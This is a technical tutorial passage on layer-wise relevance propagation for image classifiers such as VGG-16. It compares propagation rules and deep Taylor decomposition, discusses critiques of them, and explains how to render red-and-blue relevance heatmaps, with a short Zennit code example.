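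This should be rare in VGG-16, where every neuron above the first convolution has at least 576 inputs, though sparse data make it more likely. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* found the rule quite unstable when many inputs or weights were zero, and used z-plus instead.

The z-plus rule needs at least one positive contribution. An active ReLU neuron always has one, though it may be the bias. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, the residual sums, which add a block's output to its input, can have two negative terms. There, z-plus lost 45% of the network's output in the median image.

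When a logit is negative, the z-plus rule can give relevance the wrong sign even if the total is right. The second class in the small network had a logit of −1, the sum of contributions of −3 and 2. The rule assigns the whole −1 to the unit that contributed 2, so the only unit that raised the logit turns blue. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, warn that LRP-alpha-beta can invert the sign of the entire map in this way. Using LRP-0 in the last layer avoids the problem.

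### One entropy problem behind several rules

Gibaru and Nyiri derive several of the rules from a single optimisation problem. They treat relevance as a conserved flow along the connections that carried a nonzero contribution in the forward pass.

Many flows conserve relevance. To choose one, they assign each connection a reference number $\rho_{jk}$ taken from the forward pass. They then look for the flow whose division at each neuron is closest to the reference, measured by relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of proportions match. The only solution is

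$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{\rho_{jk}}{\sum_i \rho_{ik}}\,R_k .$$

Using the signed contributions $z_{jk}$ as the reference gives LRP-0, using only their positive parts gives z-plus, and using the bracket in the alpha-beta formula gives LRP-alpha-beta. The theorem also covers LRP-gamma, with $z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^+$ as the reference, but not LRP-epsilon, which breaks the conservation requirement.

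This puts the rules in one family, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them. The minimum entropy is always zero because some flow can always match the reference exactly, so the rules differ only in their reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem doesn't single out a reference or guarantee a faithful map.

Negative contributions also need an extra assumption. Relative entropy works with positive proportions, so the comparison between the flow and the reference uses absolute values. If the reference divides one unit of relevance into 2 and −1, a flow of 2/3 and 1/3 matches it as well as a flow of 2 and −1 does, because the absolute values are in the ratio 2 to 1 in both. An added requirement that the signs of the flow agree with those of the reference excludes the all-positive flow. The blue in an LRP-0 map therefore comes from that requirement, not from minimising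 the entropy.

Changing what the entropy compares does produce a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which compares the flow with the reference connection by connection instead of comparing proportions at each neuron. In an example with two routes from one input to an output of 5, z-plus sends 4 along the first route because it uses only the last layer, while the new rule uses both layers and sends 3.33.

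However, the new rule's result depends on the arbitrary scale of the hidden units, which makes the explanation hard to interpret. Multiplying a hidden unit by 9 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the new rule's figure from 3.33 to 4.29, while the z-plus figure stays at 4. The new rule's default version also uses only positive contributions, so it produces no blue for a positive logit either.

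### Why LRP-0 maps are noisy

The previous section showed that relevance under LRP-0 equals activation times gradient in the layers above Conv4_3. The same argument works for any layer, so using LRP-0 down to the input gives each pixel a relevance equal to its value times the gradient of the logit, which is Gradient × Input. This equivalence requires ReLUs and winner-take-all pooling. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, which uses a smoother activation function and layer normalisation, Gibaru and Nyiri found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the LRP-0 and Gradient × Input maps.

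In a ReLU network, the gradient of the logit with respect to a pixel is a sum over the paths between them. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active and it passes through the largest input at every max-pooling step. Otherwise it contributes nothing, so a small change in the image can add or remove a path's whole contribution.

A neuron with contributions of 5 and −5.001 is off and passes back no relevance. If the second contribution changes to −4.999, the neuron turns on with an activation of 0.001. If the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation is 3, the neuron's relevance is only 0.003. LRP-0 divides this into 15 and −14.997, so a strong red value and a strong blue value appear even though the logit has barely changed.

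Under z-plus, the same neuron passes down at most its own relevance, which goes to zero as the neuron approaches the switching point. Gibaru and Nyiri describe this as replacing the switch with the fraction $z_k/P_k$, the share of the positive input left after inhibition. This fraction is 0.6 in the example neuron and 0.0002 in this one. LRP-gamma also avoids the jump, because its limit of $1/\gamma$ applies to a relevance that is going to zero.

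VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, so some are always close to switching on or off. Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs, which switched 176 ReLUs and changed which input was largest in 2,785 pooling windows. The LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for z-plus and two versions of alpha-beta. When a different input becomes the largest in a pooling window, the map can change abruptly under any of these rules, which may explain part of the smaller changes under z-plus and alpha-beta.

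Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the noise to gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients in deep ReLU networks to vary erratically between nearby inputs. They found that LRP-0 did noticeably worse on VGG-16 than on the shallower CaffeNet, and they attribute the gap to depth. The datasets also differed, so the comparison does not isolate depth, but the result is consistent with the switching account because a deeper network has more switches on every path.

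Nyiri and Gibaru describe the problem as division by small numbers. In a ReLU network this is only half right, because the neuron's relevance shrinks together with its sum, and the quotient is just the gradient. The trouble comes from large contributions that nearly cancel. Their solution, Relative LRP, removes the division anyway. Apart from constants that depend only on the layer's shape, it uses

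$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{M_k}\,R_k,$$

where $M_k$ is the number of inputs to the neuron. The example neuron then gives (1, −0.5, 0.25), with the same balance of red and blue as LRP-0.

The difference appears when several neurons feed the same map. Take two neurons with a relevance of 1 and three inputs each, whose sums are 1.5 and 0.1. LRP-0 passes down 1 from each. Relative LRP passes down 0.5 from the first and 0.033 from the second, so the first neuron counts fifteen times as much. LRP-epsilon gives the same values, apart from the overall scale, when epsilon is far larger than the sums, so relative LRP can be thought of as this extreme case of LRP-epsilon with no parameter to tune.

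Nyiri and Gibaru state that their rule conserves relevance only up to a multiplicative factor, but the factor differs from neuron to neuron. One can still rank the pixels of a map, but the relevance summed over a region no longer equals that region's share of the logit.

The same paper offers some evidence that negative relevance is worth keeping. Nyiri and Gibaru trained a small network on handwritten digits with grey backgrounds, then kept only the most relevant pixels of each test image and blackened the rest. As they raised the share of pixels kept from about 20% to 80%, accuracy fell for every rule, which suggested to them that the negative pixels also mattered. When they instead ranked pixels by the absolute value of Relative LRP, keeping only the top 5% gave an accuracy above 98%. Many of the negative pixels seemed to lie close to the digit.

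### Rules for pixels and early layers

The rules above fit hidden layers, where activations are never negative. Input pixels can be negative because torchvision's usual preprocessing subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, which gives the first colour channel a range of about −2.12 to 2.25. A pixel of roughly medium brightness then has a value near zero, so LRP-0 assigns it almost no relevance, whatever it shows.

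The z-B rule, also called the box rule, takes the permitted range into account. With $l_j$ and $h_j$ as the lowest and highest possible values of pixel $j$,

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{x_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - h_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i \left(x_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^+ - h_i w_{ik}^-\right)}\,R_k .$$

For a positive weight, the numerator is the weight times the pixel's distance from its lowest value. For a negative weight, it is the size of the weight times the pixel's distance from its highest value. Neither can be negative, and medium-bright pixels receive relevance too. The rule comes from deep Taylor decomposition. It conserves relevance and assigns none to the bias. It is the "Box" in the name of Zennit's EpsilonGammaBox composite.

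The flat rule ignores both pixels and weights. A neuron with $n_k$ inputs gives each of them the same amount:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{R_k}{n_k}.$$

The flat rule conserves relevance and spreads it evenly over the neuron's input patch. The example neuron would give 0.5 to each input, including the one that inhibited it. Applying the rule to more of the early layers makes the map coarser. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that the rule is unsuitable for dense layers, where every unit below would receive the same relevance and all location information would be lost.

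Neither rule creates any new blue. A pixel can turn blue only if it feeds a first-layer neuron that already has negative relevance.

### Composites

According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the usual composite uses LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon with a small epsilon in the dense layers, LRP-alpha-beta in the convolutional layers, and the flat or z-B rule at the pixels.

A composite treats dense layers differently because negative relevance, shown in blue, can arise in two ways. A unit can receive it by inhibiting a neuron that supports the class or by exciting one that counts against the class. LRP-0 includes both cases. It also assigns positive relevance, shown in red, to a unit that inhibits a neuron that counts against the class. Over many convolutions these terms accumulate and nearly cancel. A composite with z-plus in the convolutions drops all inhibition there, but keeps the negative relevance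 that the dense layers have already assigned to features that count against the class.

The small network from the previous section shows the effect. LRP-0 gave its two hidden units relevances of 3 and −2. Carrying these down with z-plus gives:

- From the first hidden unit: (2.4, 0, 0.6).
- From the second hidden unit: (0, −1.33, −0.67).
- In total: (2.4, −1.33, −0.07), which adds up to the logit of 1.

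Applying LRP-0 in every layer gave the inputs relevances of (5, −4, 0), and applying z-plus in every layer gave (0.8, 0, 0.2). The composite still gives the second input negative relevance, but only a third as much as LRP-0 did.

In early layers, the concern is readability. Nyiri and Gibaru explain that these layers are close to the picture people will look at, so relevance needs to be smoother there. LRP-gamma smooths relevance by spreading it over the units that jointly excite a neuron. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* places LRP-gamma in the upper layers instead, which contradicts both this explanation and the two VGG-16 composites below that use the rule.

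| Layers | *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* | Kohlbrenner and colleagues | Chormai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | LRP-0 | LRP-0 or small epsilon | LRP-0 |
| Block 5 | LRP-epsilon | LRP-alpha-beta | LRP-0 |
| Block 4 | LRP-epsilon | LRP-alpha-beta | gamma 0.1 |
| Block 3 | gamma 0.25 | LRP-alpha-beta | gamma 0.25 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | gamma 0.25 | LRP-alpha-beta | gamma 0.5 |

The first two also replace the rule at the first convolution with a pixel rule, which is z-B in the first column and either flat or z-B in the second.

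Chormai and colleagues use larger gammas in layers closer to the pixels, so the limit on blue per unit of relevance falls from 10 in block 4 to 4 in block 3 and 2 in the first two blocks. Inhibition counts fully near the output, where the network compares features, and counts less and less towards the image.

The three composites can produce similar pixel maps but different maps at Conv4_3, because they use different rules in block 5. LRP-0, which Chormai and colleagues use there, keeps all the inhibition. LRP-epsilon keeps the balance of red and blue at each neuron but reduces both at weakly activated neurons. The composite of Kohlbrenner and colleagues uses alpha 1 and beta 0, which removes the inhibition in block 5, so blue at Conv4_3 can come only from the dense layers. Anyone studying counter-evidence inside Conv4_3 should therefore choose the block 5 rule first.

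Kohlbrenner and colleagues used VGG-16 to explain the classes "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" for a photograph containing both animals. Applying LRP-0 in every layer gave a jumble of fine red and blue speckles. Applying LRP-alpha-beta in every layer gave clean outlines but marked much the same areas for both classes. With the composite, the "tiger cat" map showed red on the cat's fur pattern and blue on regions that contradicted the class. Using the flat rule in the first three convolutions blurred the fur into a broader patch, and using it in every convolution left only a coarse blob over the animal.

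## Deep Taylor decomposition as a backend

The Keras library iNNvestigate lists "Deep Taylor" separately from LRP, but the original method is an LRP composite that uses z-plus in every layer above the first and a bounded rule at the pixels. It differs in how its rules are justified. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) pointed out that people chose LRP rules mainly by heuristics, and set out to derive the rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value and slopes there.

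### One expansion per neuron

One could apply a Taylor expansion to the whole network at once. This requires finding an image close to the photograph for which the score is zero, such as the same street with the building blurred away. Each pixel's relevance is then the difference in its value between the two images times the slope of the score with respect to that pixel. For a deep network, this search is slow and can fail. Samek and colleagues add that few of the points it can reach are meaningful images, and that networks behave erratically on the others.

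Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this one hard expansion with many easy ones:

1. Take a neuron $k$ and treat its relevance $R_k$ as a function of the activations $a_j$ in the layer below.
2. Find a root point $\tilde a$, a nearby set of activations for which this function is zero.
3. Expand $R_k$ to first order around the root point.
4. Assign each term to its input: $R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_j}\big|_{\tilde a}\,(a_j - \tilde a_j)$.
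5. Add up what each lower unit receives from all the neurons above it, and repeat one layer down.

Step 1 needs an assumption, because a neuron's relevance also depends on everything above it. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues assume that $R_k = a_k c_k$, where $c_k$, the neuron's entry in the context vector, is positive and locally constant. The relevance then behaves like a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are $c_k$ times the original ones, so it is zero exactly where the neuron's activation is zero.

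At the output, the factor $c_j$ is 1. The tutorial argues that $c_j$ is nearly constant in lower layers because the activation $a_j$ affects it only through two nested sums over many units.

### The root point behind z-plus

A neuron with inputs (2, 1, 1), weights (1, −1, 0.5), no bias and a factor of 1 has a value and relevance of 1.5. Its value is zero everywhere on a plane, so step 2 has many possible answers. The z-plus rule comes from reducing only the inputs that excite the neuron, all in the same proportion, until its relevance reaches zero.

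The exciting inputs contribute 2.5 in total and the inhibiting input contributes −1. The exciting total therefore has to fall from 2.5 to 1, which is 40% of its present level. This gives the root point (0.8, 1, 0.4). The slopes are the weights, so the terms are

$$1\,(2-0.8)=1.2,\qquad -1\,(1-1)=0,\qquad 0.5\,(1-0.4)=0.3 .$$

The relevance scores add up to 1.5 and match the z-plus shares in the earlier comparison of rules. The second input gets zero relevance because its value is the same at the root point.

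A ReLU has a kink at zero, and its slope is zero on the inactive side. The derivation in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* therefore uses a point just before the neuron switches off, where the slopes still equal the weights.

### Other search directions give other rules

The search can also follow a different line. If it starts at the activations and moves along a direction $v$, the point where the relevance reaches zero gives

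$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{v_j\,w_{jk}}{\sum_i v_i\,w_{ik}}\,R_k .$$

Each choice of $v$ is a propagation rule. The table shows five of these rules applied to the same neuron, with limits of −3 and 3 for z-B and a gamma of 0.25.

| Rule | Direction | Root point | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| w-squared | (1, −1, 0.5) | (1.33, 1.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.17) |
| z-B | (5, −2, 4) | (1.17, 1.33, 0.33) | (0.83, 0.33, 0.33) |
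| z-plus | (2, 0, 1) | (0.8, 1, 0.4) | (1.2, 0, 0.3) |
| LRP-gamma | (2.5, 1, 1.25) | (0.24, 0.29, 0.12) | (1.76, −0.71, 0.44) |
| LRP-0 | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, −1, 0.5) |

The w-squared rule searches for a root point in the direction of the weights, which gives the nearest one. The relevance shares depend only on the squared weights, so the rule suits unbounded inputs. In a hidden layer, the root point could contain negative activations, which a ReLU can't produce. The z-B rule moves pixels that excite the neuron towards their lowest permitted value and pixels that inhibit it towards their highest.

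LRP-gamma and LRP-0 lower the second input, which is inhibiting, on the way to the root point. Lowering it would increase the neuron's activation, so its term is negative and appears blue. The w-squared and z-B rules raise this input instead, so it receives positive relevance because it is lower than at the root point. Under z-B, a red pixel can therefore be one that would have inhibited a first-layer neuron if it had been brighter.

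LRP-0 has the most distant root point in the table, with every activation at zero. Samek and colleagues attribute spurious negative relevance to a similarly distant reference point in the expansion of a whole network. If the same happens when each neuron is expanded separately, some of the blue in an LRP-0 map reflects the choice of root point rather than evidence against the class.

### The condition on biases

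The 2015 derivation requires every bias to be zero or negative, which guarantees that the z-plus search reaches a point where the neuron's output is zero. Once all exciting inputs are switched off, only the inhibition and the bias remain, and neither can raise the output above zero.

If the example neuron has a bias of 1.5, its value is 3. Switching off both exciting inputs leaves −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron is still active and no root point exists on this path. The z-plus search fails only when the bias exceeds the total inhibition, so a positive bias of 1 or less would cause no problem here.

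Pretrained VGG-16 doesn't meet the condition, because ordinary training doesn't restrict the sign of a bias. Printing `model.features[0].bias` in torchvision shows biases of both signs. The pretrained CaffeNet and GoogleNet didn't meet it either, so Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that receives relevance. In the example, the exciting contributions and the bias add up to 4, and the three inputs get (1.5, 0, 0.375). The other 1.125 goes to the bias and never reaches a pixel. Relevance is still conserved, but the corresponding root point has the bias partly switched off, which no image can do.

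The 2017 tutorial recommends forcing biases to zero or below during training, preferring sum-pooling to max-pooling, and using few dense layers because relevance spreads too widely in them. VGG-16 fits these recommendations poorly because it has five max-pooling layers and three dense layers.

### What the preset does to a VGG map

When the z-plus rule propagates relevance down from a positive logit, no layer has negative relevance. At Conv4_3, all 401,408 values are zero or positive, so none cancel when summed over channels. The z-B rule also keeps pixel relevance zero or positive, so the finished map is red and white. With a negative logit, the whole map is blue instead, but the derivation doesn't cover that case because it assumes a non-negative score.

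The derivation also treats a score of zero as meaning that the object is absent. This was true of the small networks in the 2015 paper, which learned to output 100 when a certain kind of digit was present and 0 otherwise. But in VGG-16, adding the same constant to all 1,000 logits leaves every probability unchanged, so a "castle" logit of zero doesn't mean that there is no castle.

Pooling also differs from the settings of Chormai and colleagues. The 2015 recipe uses the averaging convention instead of winner-take-all, so Conv4_3 has far fewer zeros. Software may not follow the recipe here, so its pooling rule is worth checking.

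The name "deep Taylor" also doesn't specify which rule is applied at the pixels. iNNvestigate's `BoundedDeepTaylor` class takes the lowest and highest input values, which z-B needs. The plain `DeepTaylor` class lists no such settings, and the VGG-16 example in iNNvestigate's README creates a "deep_taylor" analyzer without bounds. Anyone who wants z-B at the pixels should choose the bounded class explicitly. Its documentation also warns that it does not support batch normalisation.

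In Zennit, a user can build the same composite from the `ZPlus` and `ZBox` rules. The `EpsilonGammaBox` composite in Zennit's VGG-16 example also uses `ZBox` at the pixel layer, but its rules for the hidden layers can produce blue.

The bounds have to match the preprocessing. Torchvision's usual normalisation gives values between about −2.12 and 2.64 across the three colour channels, so the −3 and 3 in Zennit's example are safe, though slightly wider than necessary. The Keras preprocessing for VGG subtracts channel means from values between 0 and 255 without rescaling them, so the bounds should be roughly −124 and 151. If the bounds are too narrow, the shares are no longer guaranteed to be positive. For example, with bounds of 0 and 1 on a normalised image, a pixel at −2 can receive blue relevance only because the bounds are wrong.

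### When a red-only map is useful

Deep Taylor suits a user who wants to locate the supporting features and compare maps across images or networks. The 2017 tutorial illustrates its stability with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. For inputs of 1.01 and 1, Gradient × Input gives (1.01, 0). If the inputs are swapped, the relevance jumps to (0, 1.01). Deep Taylor gives (0.51, 0.5) and then (0.5, 0.51), so a tiny change in the inputs changes the explanation only slightly.

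In 2015 experiments, Montavon and colleagues trained networks to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. A Taylor expansion of the whole network around its nearest root lost much of the relevance, while deep Taylor with z-B conserved it and covered the digit more completely. On ImageNet photographs, deep Taylor produced similar-looking maps for CaffeNet and GoogleNet. LRP-alpha-beta with alpha 2 and beta 1 was less consistent, giving overly sparse maps on GoogleNet and a lot of negative relevance on the digits.

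Each method had advantages in that comparison. The LRP maps were sharper, assigned less relevance to irrelevant parts of the image, and showed less of the grid pattern that a convolution with a large step leaves. The comparison relied largely on looking at the maps and did not include VGG-16.

Deep Taylor is the wrong choice for anyone who wants counter-evidence. The 2015 paper states that requiring positive relevance means assuming a model "devoid of contradictory evidence". In the castle photograph from Montavon's tutorial, "church" came fairly close behind "castle", and a reader might well want to know what counted against "castle". A deep Taylor map would have no blue in it even if half the network had counted against the class, so the lack of blue doesn't indicate how contested the decision was. The map may also change little if one explains "church" instead, since Gu, Yang and Tresp,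 among others, found that LRP explanations did not discriminate between classes.

The 2017 tutorial recommends deep Taylor as the default and suggests alpha 2 and beta 1 in the hidden layers if negative relevance is needed or the maps are too diffuse. These settings bring blue back, but only in a fixed proportion. For red and blue maps of Conv4_3, LRP-0 or LRP-gamma above that layer is a better starting point because the amount of blue then depends on the strength of the inhibition.

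### Sixt and Landgraf's critique

Several reviews had cited the Taylor derivation as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined whether it justifies that trust. A ReLU network is linear only within certain regions of its input space. Each region has its own gradient, and crossing into another usually switches some ReLU on or off. A first-order expansion is exact if the root point and the input lie in the same region, but otherwise its error can be arbitrarily large. Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer doesn't relax this requirement, since the root point for an inner layer must still lie in the region fixed by the layers above.

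They then considered what happens when the root points stay fixed while a layer's input varies slightly. In that case, apart from a constant, the relevance of the input is

$$\nabla f(x)\odot(x-\tilde x),$$

where $f$ is the logit, $\tilde x$ is the root point and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. With a root point at zero this is Gradient × Input. The elaborate derivation thus leads back to the noisy gradient that it was supposed to improve on.

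Root points that move with the input, as those of z-plus do, cause the opposite trouble. The next expansion down takes the slope of the relevance, and that slope now includes the speed at which the root point moves. A chain of two layers that pass a value of 2 along unchanged is enough to show the effect:

- Fix the upper root point at 1. The relevance of the activation $a$ is $a - 1$, which is 1 at $a = 2$ and has a slope of 1.
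- Put the upper root point at half of $a$ instead. It is again at 1, and the relevance $a/2$ is again 1, but the slope is 0.5.

Expanding one layer further down, around a root point close to zero, gives the input a relevance of 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. A root point that moved three times as fast as $a$ would give it −4. The input can therefore receive any relevance without a visible change at the upper layer.

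Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can justify any explanation this way. The chain relies on their general definition, which does not require relevance to be zero at the root point. Requiring zero would remove the freedom here, but not in wider layers, where a whole plane of points has zero relevance. They also note that deep Taylor has no counterpart to the four axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value.

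In practice nobody computes those slopes. The usual rules treat $c_k$ as constant, which ignores its dependence on how the root points move. Their root points must still satisfy the conditions of the theory. Sixt and Landgraf tested whether they do, using 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten units and no positive biases. They compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at the root points. Two points can share a region only if their gradients are equal, so the gradients should have matched 100% of the time. Every rule fell short, and LRP-gamma with a gamma of 1 reached only 38.7%. For the same rule, 13.85% of the root points left the network's output unchanged, so those points could hardly explain the output.

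A random toy network is enough to refute a general guarantee, which was Sixt and Landgraf's aim, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs in VGG-16. They expect deeper networks to do worse because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

The factor can vary even when the root point is in the right region. In the small network from the earlier sections, the logit is twice the first hidden unit minus the second. The first hidden unit has a value of 1.5 and a z-plus relevance of 1, so its factor is about 0.67. Moving the inputs from (2, 1, 1) towards (0.8, 1, 0.4) keeps both hidden units active until the end. But a third of the way along, at (1.6, 1, 0.8), the logit is already zero. The first hidden unit still has a value of 1 there, while its relevance and factor are both zero.

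Two hidden units are an extreme case, and VGG-16 averages over far more. The argument from nested sums is still weaker than it looks, because it concerns a change in one activation, whereas the search for a z-plus root point reduces every excitatory input at once.

Composites depart further from the theory. The 2015 version that needs no extra training derives each layer's factor from z-plus in the layer above, so it covers z-plus everywhere except at the first layer. With LRP-0 near the output, factors can be negative, like the −4 in the small network's context vector. The formula for the shares still works, but relevance is no longer guaranteed to be positive. The composite of Chormai and colleagues is therefore related to deep Taylor but is not an instance of it.

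### A guide to rules, with tests to decide

Deep Taylor can be justified without a proof that its maps are correct. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted mathematical definition of an explanation, and they present the theory as a framework for LRP. The framework is useful because it explains why pixels need a different rule from hidden layers and what each rule uses as its point of comparison. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* also uses deep Taylor to justify LRP, but it bases the choice of rule at each layer on explanation quality.

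The 2017 tutorial advises trying a wider set of rules if neither the deep Taylor rules nor alpha 2 and beta 1 give satisfactory maps, and selecting the best by pixel-flipping. This test removes the most relevant features first and records how fast the score falls. Patch flipping is the same test with larger pieces of the image.

These works all appeared before Sixt and Landgraf's 2022 critique and don't answer it. Sixt and Landgraf object that this approach leaves the choice of rule to the user, and they see no way to repair the theory. More recent work still builds on deep Taylor. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) uses it as background for its own method and notes that the user must choose where to put the root point and how to redistribute the bias.

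The critique damages the backend's reputation more than the backend itself. The z-plus formula guarantees positive shares, conserves relevance once positive biases are counted, and stays steady near a ReLU's switching point, all without depending on a Taylor expansion. But none of these properties shows that the red areas are the ones VGG-16 relied on. Sixt and Landgraf also recommend tests, and they advise using more than one explanation method and a range of measures.

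## From Conv4_3 to a red and blue picture

There are three ways to turn relevance at Conv4_3 into an image: sum it over channels and enlarge the 28 by 28 result, continue LRP down to the pixels, or ignore the weights below some layer and spread the relevance evenly from there. The resulting maps differ in sharpness and in what a red spot means.

### Enlarging the 28 by 28 map

Enlarging the map turns each cell into a square of 8 by 8 pixels, usually with interpolation to smooth the edges. A red cell marks a position where Conv4_3 units raised the logit, but the pixels that activated those units can lie up to 42 pixels outside the square because each unit responds to a region 92 pixels wide.

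*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes a network in which this gap is easy to measure. It is a trained variant of VGG-16 whose first dense layer does not use the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last convolution's output. Those rows line up with the bottom 144 rows of pixels, but only the bottom 54 rows of pixels have no influence on the score, because units in the top 5 rows also respond to pixels further down. An enlarged relevance map of the convolution's output would therefore be blank over 90 rows of pixels that can affect the score.

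They criticised Grad-CAM, a popular method that also enlarges an inner layer. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel, multiplies the whole channel by that average, adds up the channels and drops negative values. It coloured parts of the image that could not affect the trained network's output. The averaging causes this error, not the enlargement. Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 at two positions, with a gradient of 2 at one and 0 at the other. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient of 1, so each position gets 5. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 10 and 0. Relevance at Conv4_3 avoids the error because it has a separate context entry for each unit.

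### Continuing to the pixels, or spreading relevance evenly

LRP can continue from Conv4_3 through ten convolutions and three poolings to the image. This requires the full tensor of 401,408 values, because summing over the channels removes the distinction between features. LRP then passes each channel's relevance through the lower layers towards the edges and textures that activated it.

The pixel map can therefore contain colours that the enlarged map lacks. Two channels that cancel in the channel sum may respond to different pixels, and the pixel map then shows strong red beside strong blue. The extra detail also depends on the rules chosen for the lower layers, and some of it may be noise. Chormai and colleagues propagate relevance to the pixels in this way when they draw separate components of the evidence.

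*Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) describes a compromise that spreads relevance evenly over each unit's inputs below a chosen cut-off layer, regardless of the network's weights. This amounts to using the flat rule from the cut-off down.

They tried it at the lowest convolutional layer of CaffeNet, after retraining the network on 20 classes of everyday objects. The detailed maps showed which local cues the classifier used, such as the hard edges of cutlery in pictures of tables, while the coarser maps showed which regions it relied on most. For medical images, they suggest using a coarse map to locate malignant tissue and a detailed one to check the finding.

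Bach and colleagues did not test a cut-off as high as Conv4_3, but its effect is easy to calculate. The flat rule treats all channels alike, so if the pooling layers also spread relevance evenly, the result depends only on the relevance summed over channels at each of the 28 by 28 positions. The cut-off map is then an enlargement of this sum with a stronger blur.

A 3 by 3 convolution with a step of $s$ pixels adds $2s^2/3$ to the variance of the blur in each direction, and a pooling layer adds $s^2/4$. From Conv4_3 down to the input, the total variance is about 172, which gives a standard deviation of 13 pixels. Bilinear enlargement blurs with a standard deviation of only about 3 pixels, so a map enlarged this way looks more precise than it is.

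| Method | Information used below Conv4_3 | Blur | What red marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | None | About 3 pixels | Where units raised the logit |
| Cut-off at Conv4_3 | Layer sizes and steps | About 13 pixels | The area those units respond to |
| LRP to the pixels | Weights and activations | Varies with the image | Pixels that activated those units, according to the chosen rules |

### Drawing the map

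The remaining steps turn signed numbers into colours:

1. Sum over the three colour channels of each pixel. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that this sum is the pixel's total relevance, so there is no need to compute a norm. At Conv4_3, the sum runs over the 512 channels instead.
2. Sum over small patches if the map is too fine to read.
3. Choose a limit $m$, and let −$m$ be full blue, zero white and $m$ full red.
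4. Set $m$ to a high percentile of the absolute relevance, and clip anything beyond it. Gibaru and Nyiri use the 99.5th percentile, which leaves about 250 of the 50,176 pixels at full colour. If $m$ were the maximum, a single extreme pixel could make the rest of the map almost white.
5. Apply a two-sided palette and print a colour bar beside the map.

For the tensor `R` computed earlier, the enlarged version takes a few lines:

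```python
import torch.nn.functional as F
from zennit.image import imgify

grid = R.sum(1, keepdim=True)               # 1 x 1 x 28 x 28
r = F.interpolate(grid, scale_factor=8, mode="bilinear",
                  align_corners=False)[0, 0] / 64
m = r.abs().flatten().quantile(0.995)
img = imgify((r / m).clamp(-1, 1), vmin=-1, vmax=1, cmap="bwr")
```

Enlarging the map multiplies its total relevance by 64, so dividing by 64 restores the total. The division doesn't affect the colours, but it keeps sums over regions meaningful.

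If each map has its own limit, the strongest pixel is equally dark in all of them, even if the relevance values differ greatly. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends one limit for a whole set of maps, taken from the 99th percentile of the set. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2019) likewise scales a whole tile of a tissue image at once so that its patches stay comparable. A shared limit makes amounts of relevance comparable only if every map starts from its logit, because maps that start from 1 show shares of the score.

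The colour bar matters because conventions vary. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* uses green for positive relevance and red for negative, while Bach and colleagues use green for neutral areas.

A small grid shows how other scales mislead:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 & 0\\ 2 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & -2 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The values add up to 10, with 14 units of red and 4 of blue. The table gives the colour of each value under five scales, where 1 is full red, −1 is full blue and 0 is white.

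| Value | Symmetric | Red and blue scaled separately | Lowest to highest | Absolute values | One-sided palette from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.125 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.25 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Scaling positive and negative values separately makes the −2 look as strong as the 8. Taking absolute values makes 2 and −2 look identical, and a palette that colors only positive values makes counter-evidence look like empty background.

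Stretching the palette from the lowest value to the highest distorts the map most, because it moves white from 0 to 3. Neutral cells turn quite blue, and the cell with a relevance of 2 also turns blue, even though it is evidence for the class. It is easy to do this by accident because `imgify` scales from lowest to highest unless the user sets `symmetric=True` or gives explicit limits. Zennit's *Visualizing Results* warns that the default can make a map look mostly negative with a blue, white and red palette.

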